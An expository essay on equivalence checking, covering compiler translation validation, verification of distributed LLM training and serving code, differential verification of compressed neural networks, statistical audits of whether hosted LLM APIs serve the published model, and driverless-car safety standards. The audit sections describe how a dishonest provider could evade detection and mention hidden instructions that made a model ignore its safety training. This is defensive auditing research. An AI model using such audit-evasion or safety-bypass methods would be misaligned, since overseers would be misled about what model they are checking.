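A compiler turns source code into machine code and rewrites it to make it faster. Proving that a compiler always does this correctly is a huge task, and every change to the compiler may require new proofs. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed an alternative called *translation validation*, in which a separate checker compares the input program with the output program each time the compiler runs. George Necula applied the idea to the GNU C compiler in 2000. Alive2, a tool from 2021, applies it to LLVM, a compiler framework that several programming languages share. Alive2 unrolls loops only a fixed number of times, so it can miss an error that first appears in a later iteration.

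If a checker verifies each translation, the compiler can be as complicated as its developers like, because a mistake matters only if it affects the program being compiled, and the checker should catch it there. But each approval covers only one translation, so every new build needs its own check.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to training large language models. Developers define a model as if it ran on one enormous device, and a framework then splits the work among thousands of GPUs. Mistakes in the split often go unnoticed because training looks normal even though the resulting model is wrong. Lu and colleagues counted 79 such bugs in the records of three training systems. These bugs are hard to find with ordinary testing, partly because splitting the sums also causes harmless rounding differences.

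TrainVerify expresses both the model's definition and the plan for splitting the model across GPUs as algebra. If two GPUs each compute part of a sum, the plan has to add the parts, and a solver checks that the total equals the original result for all inputs. The check fails if the plan omits the addition or includes a part from the wrong GPU. To keep the formulas manageable, TrainVerify shrinks the matrices in a way that provably preserves the result, and checks the model in stages. It verified plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion weights and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and the largest took up to 47 hours.

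*Regression verification* compares successive versions of the same software. Nobody has to write down what the program should do, because the old version serves as the specification. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed a method for programs whose functions call themselves. It assumes that the inner calls return equal results for equal arguments, and proves under that assumption that the old and new functions agree. If the proof succeeds, both versions give the same result whenever both finish. But developers usually release a new version to change something, so they have to say where the versions may differ and prove equivalence everywhere else. This brings back part of the work of writing a specification.

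### Refinement

Compilers often make correct changes that break strict equivalence. In C, overflow in ordinary signed integers has no defined result, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. If x is such an integer, the compiler may therefore replace (x\*2)/2 with x, even though the two can behave differently on a real machine. It must not replace x with (x\*2)/2, because that would introduce undefined results where the original had none.

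The new program in this example *refines* the old one, meaning that the old program allowed every behaviour the new one can have. Equivalence requires refinement in both directions. Alive2 checks only for refinement, because a checker that required equivalence would reject many correct optimisations.

A certifier might prefer refinement too, since it can pass a candidate that is safer because it does less. Suppose the retailer's old system may either refuse a suspicious refund or pass it to a human, and the new one always passes it to a human. The new system fails an equivalence check but refines the old one. If none of the old system's possible actions were harmful, none of the new one's are either.

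For language models, however, refinement rules out almost nothing. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible reply some probability, so every other model refines it, including one that always gives the worst reply. A useful version would have to limit how much more likely each reply may become, as Vyas and colleagues do with their multiplicative tolerance. Refinement can also fail to protect secrets. For example, a program that prints a bit of the user's password refines one that may print either 0 or 1.

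### Where the proofs stop

No tool can decide equivalence for arbitrary programs. Given any program P, let A be a program that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. Let B always return 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when P never finishes, so a tool that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether any given program ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Equivalence checkers therefore handle only circuits, bounded loops or programs of a certain form, or they sometimes give no answer. Equivalence is decidable for neural networks of fixed size, but not necessarily in a practical amount of time.

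A proof also covers only the behaviour included in the mathematical model. Suppose one program compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake, while another always checks every letter. They accept the same passwords, so they are equivalent in a model that includes only outputs. But an attacker who times the first program can work out the password one letter at a time. Power consumption and memory use can leak information in similar ways.

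TrainVerify's proof does not cover the code that runs on each GPU or the libraries that pass data between GPUs, and it treats numbers as exact. Exact arithmetic removes the rounding noise that hampers testing, but the proof therefore puts no limit on the rounding differences that can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought.

Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, study software closer to what people run. Their tool, EMERGE, compares two programs that serve the same language model with the same weights, one from the Hugging Face Transformers library and one from vLLM, which is optimised for speed. It looks for pieces of the two calculations that give matching values, proposes a general rule that would explain the match, and tries to prove the rule with a solver. If the piece is a block of GPU code that the solver can't analyse, EMERGE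 tests the rule on random inputs instead. Across five models, the largest with 12 billion weights, it used 86 such rules, of which it proved 64 and tested 22. Its finding of equivalence therefore depends partly on testing, including for much of the attention mechanism, in which a language model combines information from different words.

EMERGE also follows only the paths that its inputs exercise. It found 10 of 13 known bugs, and missed two of the others because its inputs never triggered the faulty branch. It found eight new bugs too, one of which resembles the 8-bit example. vLLM's version of the first Qwen model lacked a scaling step for long inputs. Every input below the model's basic length would have passed a comparison, but longer ones could produce wrong outputs without an error message.

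Finally, even a perfect proof of equivalence leaves the candidate with all the reference's faults, and Lu and colleagues say explicitly that they assume the model's original definition is correct. If each approved system becomes the reference for the next, a fault can persist for years, which is a familiar worry about medical devices.

### Two networks with different weights

TrainVerify and EMERGE compare two ways of carrying out the same calculation. Compressing or retraining a model changes the calculation itself, because it changes the weights. Common forms of compression are *quantization*, which stores weights with fewer digits, and *pruning*, which removes weights or whole neurons. The original and modified networks will rarely give exactly equal outputs, so the definition of equivalence needs a tolerance.

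Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use two standard definitions. Networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ are *$\varepsilon$-equivalent* on a set of inputs $X$ if

$$\|f_1(x)-f_2(x)\|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in X.$$

Two networks are *top-1 equivalent* if they give the highest score to the same class for every $x\in X$. Neither property implies the other. If the reference scores "cat" 2.00 and "dog" 1.99 and the candidate swaps the two numbers, the outputs are within 0.02 of each other but the answers differ. Two networks may also both answer "cat" with very different scores. Top-1 equivalence seems more relevant for an aircraft system that advises the pilot which way to turn, since the pilot acts on the advice and not on the score.

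Both properties are coNP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. No known method is therefore fast in every case. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, and checkers have to handle many combinations at once.

The obvious way to compare two networks, subtracting one's range of possible outputs from the other's, can overstate their difference because it ignores that both receive the same input. Suppose the reference network computes 1.9x and the candidate computes 2x, for x between −2 and 2. Their outputs range from −3.8 to 3.8 and from −4 to 4, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 7.8. The actual difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.2 in magnitude.

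*Differential verification* keeps track of the difference itself, layer by layer. If $u$ and $v$ are the values that enter a layer in the two networks, and $\Delta=u-v$, then after multiplying by the weights $W$ and adding the constants $b$ the difference is

$$(W_1u+b_1)-(W_2v+b_2)=W_1\Delta+(W_1-W_2)v+(b_1-b_2).$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add what is new in this layer. When compression changes the weights only slightly, the new part is small. A ReLU then leaves a difference between 0 and the difference that entered it. The tool doesn't compute the exact value, so its bound becomes looser at each ReLU that might be on or off. If the final bound exceeds $\varepsilon$, the tool splits the region of inputs and repeats the analysis on each half. A bound that stays too large doesn't prove that the networks differ, because the bound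 may be too loose.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) illustrates the benefit of tracking differences directly, using a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other puts the difference between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff, an earlier tool that tracked differences, narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56, and NeuroDiff narrows it to between −1.65 and 1.18. If the outputs may differ by at most $\varepsilon=2$, only NeuroDiff could certify the pair. On larger examples, it ran up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

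Teuber and colleagues improved the method in a tool called VeryDiff, which records where each piece of uncertainty came from so that more of it cancels. One of their benchmarks takes networks that advise pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, each with 300 hidden neurons, and compares them with pruned versions at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 150 of the 306 questions and found a real disagreement in 153. The best rival, a general verification tool, proved equivalence in 121, and VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster on questions that both solved.

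Those results are close to complete, but the method works less well when developers retrain a network after pruning it, as they often do to recover accuracy. Retraining changes all the weights, so the difference terms grow. On 3,200 questions about retrained networks for recognising handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 484 cases and found a disagreement in 310. It could not answer the remaining three quarters within two minutes each.

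### Requiring agreement only where the reference is confident

Tracking differences did not help with top-1 equivalence, and it slowed the tool down. This is because the reference network's top scores are almost tied near the boundary between two classes, so even a tiny difference can change the answer. A pruned network will nearly always change some answers there, so full agreement over a large region is usually false as well as hard to prove.

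Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property. Networks usually convert their scores into confidences that add up to 1. The candidate is *$\delta$-top-1 equivalent* to the reference if it picks the same class whenever the reference's confidence is at least $\delta$. If the reference gives class $k$ a confidence of at least $\delta$, its score for $k$ leads every other score by at least $\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$, which is about 2.2 for $\delta=0.9$. Suppose that no score differs between the networks by more than $\varepsilon$. The lead can then shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$, so class $k$ stays in front if

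$$\varepsilon<\tfrac12\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

or about 1.1 in this case. A bound on the difference is now useful, because there is a lead for it to be compared with.

VeryDiff was tested on small networks that sort particle collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where pruning is attractive because the electronics must decide extremely fast. It certified 77 cases, while the general tool certified 18. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was typically over 300 times faster. The property also covers much larger regions than the earlier work, which mostly proved agreement for inputs very close to particular images.

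The definition assumes that the reference's confidence is reliable. This fits an argument that already trusts the reference, but it adds another assumption. The candidate may do anything on inputs where the reference's confidence is below $\delta$, so the guarantee is weak when a tool can only prove the property for a very high $\delta$. For three of the networks, both tools needed a $\delta$ of 0.9999999. A certifier would have to ask how often the reference is that confident in practice, and whether it is that confident in the difficult cases.

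### How far this is from a language model

The largest networks in the VeryDiff experiments have three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) goes up to about 23 million, with a pruned network that classifies small colour photographs. Its main aim is to relax the requirement, so that the outputs must stay within $\varepsilon$ for a stated share of inputs, such as 99.99%, rather than for every input. For a network with 5% of its neurons pruned, the relaxed requirement made the certified region about a fifth wider than a worst-case proof allows.

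The 99.99% is a share of the region's volume, though, not of the inputs that users send. In these experiments, 30 pixels vary at random while the rest of the photograph stays fixed. Real photographs don't vary like that, so the share of real inputs on which the networks disagree could be much larger or smaller. An attacker would also deliberately look for inputs in the remaining 0.01%.

Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, is over 17,000 times larger than SimCert's biggest network. Language models also have attention and feed each word they produce back in as input, whereas the equivalence tools described here handle simple layers with ReLUs. It is also unclear what region of inputs a proof should cover. Changing a few pixels slightly leaves a picture much the same, but this has no obvious counterpart for prompts, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

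Partial results exist for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) provides computer-checked upper limits on the error from compressing individual weight matrices, but these cover only the linear parts of the calculation. It also measures how errors grow through models of up to 7 billion weights, but these measurements don't guarantee a worst-case limit.

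| Work | What it compares | Largest model | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teuber and colleagues | Two classifiers with different weights | 2.9 million weights | Every input in a small region |
| Li and colleagues | Original and pruned classifier | 23 million weights | A stated share of a small region |
| Zhan and colleagues | Two programs serving the same weights | 12 billion weights | Paths that the inputs exercise, partly by testing |
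| Lu and colleagues | A training plan and the model's definition | 671 billion weights | All inputs, in exact arithmetic |

The first two rows concern the retailer's question, whether a model with new weights behaves like the old one. The last two answer a narrower question about much bigger models. Teuber and colleagues point out that the existing equivalence tools for networks with different weights also lack a sound argument about the rounding errors that occur when the network runs.

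Recent work also applies the method to a single network, to show that it gives consistent answers to any two similar inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, do this for networks with layers up to 500 neurons wide, where the previous state of the art was 15 neurons. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, improve the splitting step for the same problem and call the whole area "much underexplored".

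*MUC-G4* (2025) suggests a way to avoid inheriting faults. If developers have already proved that the original network has some safety property, they can try to reuse parts of that proof to show that the compressed network has it too, not just that the two networks are similar. The old proofs carried over well to quantized networks, whose neurons mostly stay on or off as they did in the original, and less well to pruned ones. But this method needs a property that someone has written down and proved, and nobody has one for a customer-service model.

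### Equal scores and changed answers

Since nobody can prove two large language models equivalent, developers usually report that a compressed model scores about as well as the original. Singh's comparisons, described earlier, showed that models with equal scores can still give different answers. The share of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong was typically about five times the difference in accuracy.

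Singh then tested two popular quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ. He used each to reduce Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, to four bits per weight, and gave both versions the same 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their average scores over five runs were 74.28% for GPTQ and 73.70% for AWQ, a gap of only 0.58 points. But the GPTQ version was right and the AWQ version wrong on 9.12% of answers, and the reverse was true for 8.54%.

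Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample from the same collection changed which method scored higher, so a developer who picked the higher scorer would often have been relying on chance.

The number of questions needed to show that two models' scores are within a given margin depends on how often the models disagree, and surprisingly little on how hard the questions are. For the pair above, a margin of two points requires 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as Singh used, and halving the margin would quadruple the number. The scoring method can matter more than any of these factors. In one case, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text, and measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%.

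School problems and multiple-choice questions may also understate the effect of compression. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that even when compressed models had similar accuracy to the originals, they did significantly worse at writing free-form replies, which is mostly what a customer-service model does.

The share of changed answers is directly connected to the harm-rate bound. If each model always gives the same reply to a given prompt, the total variation distance between the two models on that prompt is 0 when their replies match and 1 when they differ, so the average distance $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts that get different replies. The connection is looser for models that choose their replies at random, but *Sirius-Tiamat* cites a study of 19 language models in which the share of changed answers was close to the average total variation distance.

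The scores of Singh's two versions differ by little more than half a point, but the versions got different results on 17.66% of the problems, so their replies must have differed on at least that many. If the retailer's conversations behaved like those problems, the bound would allow about 177,000 extra harms in a million daily conversations. Most of the changed replies would presumably do no harm. To find out which ones do, the retailer would have to read them and decide what counts as harm.

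## Checking that a hosted model is the published one

Some developers publish the weights of their language models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Most customers pay a provider to do this and see only the replies. A provider can save money by running a compressed version instead, and customers may not notice. Auditors therefore compare providers' replies with those of the published model, which is the most routine use of indistinguishability tests on language models.

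A provider can also serve a model incorrectly by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its servers from choosing the most likely next token. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The auditor of a hosted model has several advantages that a safety certifier usually lacks. The auditor can download the published model, which serves as the reference, and draw as many replies from it as the test needs. The auditor also chooses the prompts and can take them from the customer's work. The provider has promised the published model itself, so nobody has to decide which replies are better or safer. In safety certification, the reference may be a person or a model that no longer runs, the inputs in deployment are partly unknown, and developers usually want the candidate to differ from the reference.

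### Comparing two samples of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out the basic method in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor chooses some prompts and collects two samples of replies to them, one from the published weights, with distribution $P$, and one from the provider, with distribution $Q$. The auditor then tests the null hypothesis that $P=Q$ on these prompts.

Even the same model rarely gives the same long reply twice, so counting exact matches is of little use. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. They call this similarity score, $k(y,y')$, a Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) then compares similarity within each source with similarity between the sources:

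$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y').$$

Suppose the only prompt is a yes-or-no question, which the published model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the provider's model 70% of the time. Two replies from the published model match with probability 0.82, two from the provider's model match with probability 0.58, and one from each match with probability 0.66. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If both models answered "yes" equally often, the MMD would be zero.

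An MMD estimated from a limited sample is rarely exactly zero, even when the models are the same, so the auditor needs to know how large it gets by chance. The auditor draws both samples from the published model, computes the MMD, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these runs with an MMD at least as large as the one observed for the provider. If it is below 5%, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same. An auditor who can't generate so many replies can instead pool the two real samples, repeatedly split the pool at random, and recompute the MMD for each split.

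The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words combine. Suppose one model answers a safety question with "safe, proceed" half the time and "unsafe, stop" the other half, while another answers "safe, stop" or "unsafe, proceed", half the time each. Both models use each word equally often in each position, so the MMD is zero. Yet the models never give the same answer, and the total variation distance between them is 1. A small MMD therefore doesn't guarantee the small $\varepsilon$ that the harm-rate bound requires. Gao and colleagues knew of this limitation and chose the kernel because it detected common changes with few samples.

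"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" evaluates a statistical test that compares samples from a hosted model with samples from the published one. The evaluation used the start of 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts and compared five full-precision models with compressed and watermarked versions of each. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test's median *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. Power was much lower for versions with 16-bit weights, which differ very little from the 32-bit originals. It also varied between models. The test detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B every time, but the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time. In a further experiment with Gemma-2 9B, it flagged the 8-bit version 6% of the time, the same rate as when the original was compared with itself.

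In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, each one model at one provider, covering four Llama models and nine providers. Each test cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 endpoints that differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the published model. One endpoint for Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

### Using one reply per prompt

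A dishonest provider that recognises an audit can answer it with the published model, and repeated requests for the same unusual prompt are easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one only once.

For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the provider and generates 100 with the published model. The auditor then scores all 101 replies by how unexpected their words are to the published model and records where the provider's reply ranks. If the provider runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten of the provider's replies should fall in each tenth of the ranking. The auditor uses a standard statistical test to check whether the ranks are more uneven than chance would explain.

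Zhu and colleagues reliably detected hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training. They detected 4-bit compression less reliably, and neither their test nor the MMD test reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

Their small audit of live providers also shows that a test can detect a trivial difference. The MMD test flagged one Mistral endpoint every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The provider's software was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place and spoiled the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

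### Replaying the provider's random choices

Both methods need many samples because the replies are random. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of that randomness. A language model gives each possible next token a score. Common serving software then adds random noise to every score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a *seed*, a starting number that determines every later random number. If the auditor and the provider use the same seed, the auditor can feed the provider's reply through the published model, add the same noise, and work out which token the provider should have chosen at each position.

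Let $\ell_i$ be the published model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the noise and $T$ the temperature. If the auditor expects token $a$ but the provider chose $b$, the discrepancy is

$$(\ell_a+Tg_a)-(\ell_b+Tg_b).$$

Suppose the expected token has a total of 7.31. If the provider's token has a total of 7.30, a rounding difference could explain the switch. A total of 5.20 would be hard to explain by rounding. The auditor averages the gap between the two totals over many tokens, counting each match as zero.

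Token-DiFR compares the tokens a provider returns with those the published model would choose using the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider ran the right model, and the method could distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A provider running a compressed model can defeat a simpler check, which measures how surprising the replies are on average, by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. Token-DiFR still detects the compressed model because its individual token choices don't fit the seed.

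The auditor needs the provider's cooperation to set a seed. At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so anyone can run the check without a seed. However, a dishonest provider could use the real model only for requests at temperature 0. Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. One was close to the published model, and another resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

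When Karvonen and colleagues ran one Qwen model with different serving software, the discrepancies were about as large as those from a form of compression they were trying to detect. They let the user decide which differences are acceptable.

### Honest providers differ too

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for differences in how honest providers configure the same model. Providers choose different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, often without documenting them. The auditor therefore runs the published model under 16 to 19 such configurations and sets the test's threshold high enough that each would usually pass.

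The test distinguishes a change in a model's settings from the secret use of another model for some requests. New settings tend to make all the replies slightly more or less likely under the published model, while a substitute model produces a few very unlikely ones. The auditor first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations less likely than expected under the published model.

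On 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, the *API-TAIL* test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. When a provider substituted 10% of its replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, using 200 requests. When the company adapted the MMD and rank tests to allow for the same range of honest configurations, neither ever caught a 10% substitution in the company's main comparisons. *API-TAIL* also never caught a 10% substitution in one setup, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's platform.

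The choice of prompt also matters. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one kind of prompt exposed a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model in 42% of queries. Another kind exposed it in 6%, about the same as the false-alarm rate.

Closed models have no published weights, so auditors have to use the developer's own service as the reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a check of which model was answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's service but about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety evaluation run through a reseller could understate or overstate the model's harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues add that an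 endpoint that passes the check may later switch to a different model.

### Finding no difference

Twenty endpoints passed the 2024 audit, but we can't tell from a pass whether an endpoint served exactly the published model or a different version that the test could rarely detect.

Equality tests limit how often an identical model fails, usually to 5%, but not how often a different model passes. Someone who wants a pass can therefore improve their chances by collecting less data. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the candidate 3%. With 200 answers from each, the auditor would typically see two harmful answers from the reference and six from the candidate. That difference is not statistically significant, so the candidate would often pass.

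Liu and Gandy (2026) explain in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that an equality test on a large enough sample will practically always reject equality, because real distributions almost never match exactly. The result therefore depends on how much data the tester collected as well as on how much the models differ.

Medical researchers have often mistaken the absence of a significant difference for equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference.

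### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester assumes that the two systems differ by at least some margin and looks for evidence against this. The usual method is *two one-sided tests*. Suppose the retailer will accept a difference of less than half a percentage point between two models' rates of harmful answers. One test assumes that the candidate's rate is at least half a point higher than the reference's, and the other that it is at least half a point lower. If the data reject both assumptions at the 5% level, the retailer can conclude that the rates are equivalent within the margin. The candidate's true rate can't be both too high and too low, so using two tests doesn't raise the chance of wrongly concluding equivalence above 5%.

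In practice, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin. With a margin of half a point, an equality test and an equivalence test can give any combination of results:

| 90% interval for the difference (points) | Equality test finds a difference? | Equivalent within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
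| −0.9 to 1.1 | No | Not shown |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | No |

*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, provides a real example of the combination in the second row. For four of 12 language models, a paired test found a difference between the scores in the two languages. All four differences were under five points, so the scores were equivalent under the ten-point margin.

If a customer would be happy with fewer harmful answers, they can use a *non-inferiority* test, which drops the lower limit and checks only whether the hosted model is worse by the margin or more. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes this as a one-sided equivalence test, which needs fewer participants (here, fewer answers) than a two-sided one.

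### How many answers it takes

Suppose both models really give harmful answers 1% of the time, and the retailer wants an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than half a point. With separate random samples, the number of answers needed from each model is

$$n=\frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2\cdot 2p(1-p)}{m^2}=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 2\times 0.01\times 0.99}{0.005^2}\approx 6{,}800.$$

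Here $p$ is the harm rate and $m$ is the margin. The 1.645 limits false conclusions to 5%. The 1.282 gives each one-sided test a 90% chance of succeeding, so both succeed 80% of the time. Each model would produce about 68 harmful answers, and the candidate would pass if the two counts differed by no more than about 14. For non-inferiority alone, 0.842 replaces 1.282 and the required sample size falls to about 4,900.

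Because the margin is squared, making it ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many answers, or about 680,000 from each model. These figures also assume that the models are equally harmful. If the candidate's true rate were 1.25%, the retailer would need about 22,000 answers from each model for the same chance of a pass.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. The number then depends on how often exactly one of the two models gives a harmful answer. If the models' failures were unrelated, this would happen on about 2% of prompts. If it happened on only 0.5%, about 1,700 prompts would be enough. In the comparisons of compressed models that Singh collected, pairing cut the number of questions needed to roughly a quarter. For behaviours much rarer than 1%, a sample of 1,700 prompts may contain no examples.

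The margin deserves as much scrutiny as the sample size. With a harm rate of 1%, a margin of half a percentage point allows the rate to rise by half, to 1.5%. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* recommends that drug researchers justify the margin in advance and make it smaller than the standard drug's demonstrated advantage over a placebo, because otherwise a placebo might pass. Similarly, if the retailer's trusted model would give harmful answers 1% of the time with its safety filter and 1.4% without it, a candidate with no filter could pass with a margin of half a point.

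Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing from single rates to whole distributions, using a margin on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This could suit an auditor who wants positive evidence that a hosted model is close to the published one. They also propose choosing the margin from the data, based on the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. A certifier would still need to determine how much difference customers can safely accept, because a margin chosen this way reflects only the test's sensitivity.

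### When the new model is supposed to be different

Equality tests are poorly suited to judging updates because they flag any change they can detect, including improvements. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B a little further on a small set of programming examples, then compared it with the original on Wikipedia text. After one pass through the examples, the MMD test detected the change more than half the time, although the new training had nothing to do with Wikipedia. An auditor checking whether a provider serves the published model, as promised, would want to know about such a change, but a developer who had improved the model's programming ability would fail the same test.

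An equivalence test on harmful answers can also reject an improvement. If an update cuts the retailer's rate from 1% to 0.2%, the difference of 0.8 points is outside the half-point margin. The update would easily pass a non-inferiority test, probably with fewer than a thousand answers from each model.

However, that result would cover only the harms the retailer chose to count. An update that gives dangerous advice to fewer customers but reveals more of customers' personal data will still pass a non-inferiority test on dangerous advice.

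## Driverless cars and the competent and careful human driver

Vehicle law uses a human driver as the standard for driverless cars. Regulators can check whether a car avoids each collision that a good driver would avoid, or they can compare how many injuries driverless cars and human drivers cause over millions of miles. A driverless car can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still make mistakes that a good driver would not, as California's regulators found in November 2026.

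### The reference driver in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver having to watch the road. No system can avoid every collision, because another car may swerve in so close that braking can't help. The regulation therefore has to specify which collisions a system must avoid. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation uses two models to separate preventable scenarios from unpreventable ones in three types of motorway event: another car cutting in, the car ahead pulling out to reveal an obstacle, and the car ahead braking.

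One of the models represents a competent and careful human driver with a few numbers. When another car cuts in, timing starts once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes take a further 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car at 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If this driver would avoid the collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

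Imagine an automated car doing 60 km/h in heavy traffic when a car doing 24 km/h moves in front of it. The gap between them closes at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. It shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the reference driver brakes, by about 5.5 metres while the brakes build up, and by another 3.9 metres before the two speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the clock starts. For any closing speed $v$, in metres per second, the gap needed in metres is

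$$d\approx1.45v+\frac{v^2}{15.2}-0.1.$$

If the gap is 25 metres, the collision is preventable, and a system that hits the other car fails. If the gap is 15 metres, the reference driver would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 33 km/h, so the regulation does not require the system to avoid the collision.

The reference driver never looks at a phone, and in that respect is better than most real drivers, but a machine could react much faster. A system that started braking 0.2 seconds after the clock started would need a gap of only 11.5 metres, so at gaps between 11.5 and 21 metres the standard allows collisions that such a machine could avoid. These numbers also don't account for human drivers' ability to anticipate, since they may notice another driver looking for a gap and slow down before that car moves.

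Despite these faults, the test is clear. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a tester can stage the cut-in on a track. But the numbers apply only to a few motorway events, and a driverless car in a city has to deal with many more.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two instruments, one for each of two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement, to which the United States is a party.

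The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

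The Forum's members established the Global Technical Regulation in June 2026, but it does not bind manufacturers by itself. As the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, each country decides through its own rule-making whether to adopt any of it. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations.

*Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the UK's Department for Transport, quotes the central sentence of Regulation 185, which requires a driverless system, "as a general concept", to provide safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this concept. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, show that it behaves as a careful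 driver would, or both.

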